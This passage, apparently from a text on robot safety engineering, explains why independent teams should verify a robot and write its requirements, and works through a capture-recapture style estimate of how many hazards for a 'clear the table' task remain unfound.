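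The engineers who built the robot may still miss the same problems when they list their doubts as they did when they designed it. The National Academies therefore want a separate team to do the verification and collect its own test data. They also suggest that several teams write the requirements independently, because good agreement between the teams is a sign that the requirements are valid.

Comparing lists that teams made independently can roughly estimate how many hazards are missing. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards for "clear the table", another lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its 30 may be about half of all the hazards, for a total of 60. The two lists together contain 50, which leaves about ten that neither team found. The true number is probably higher, because hazards that one team misses are often hard for the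 other to find too.
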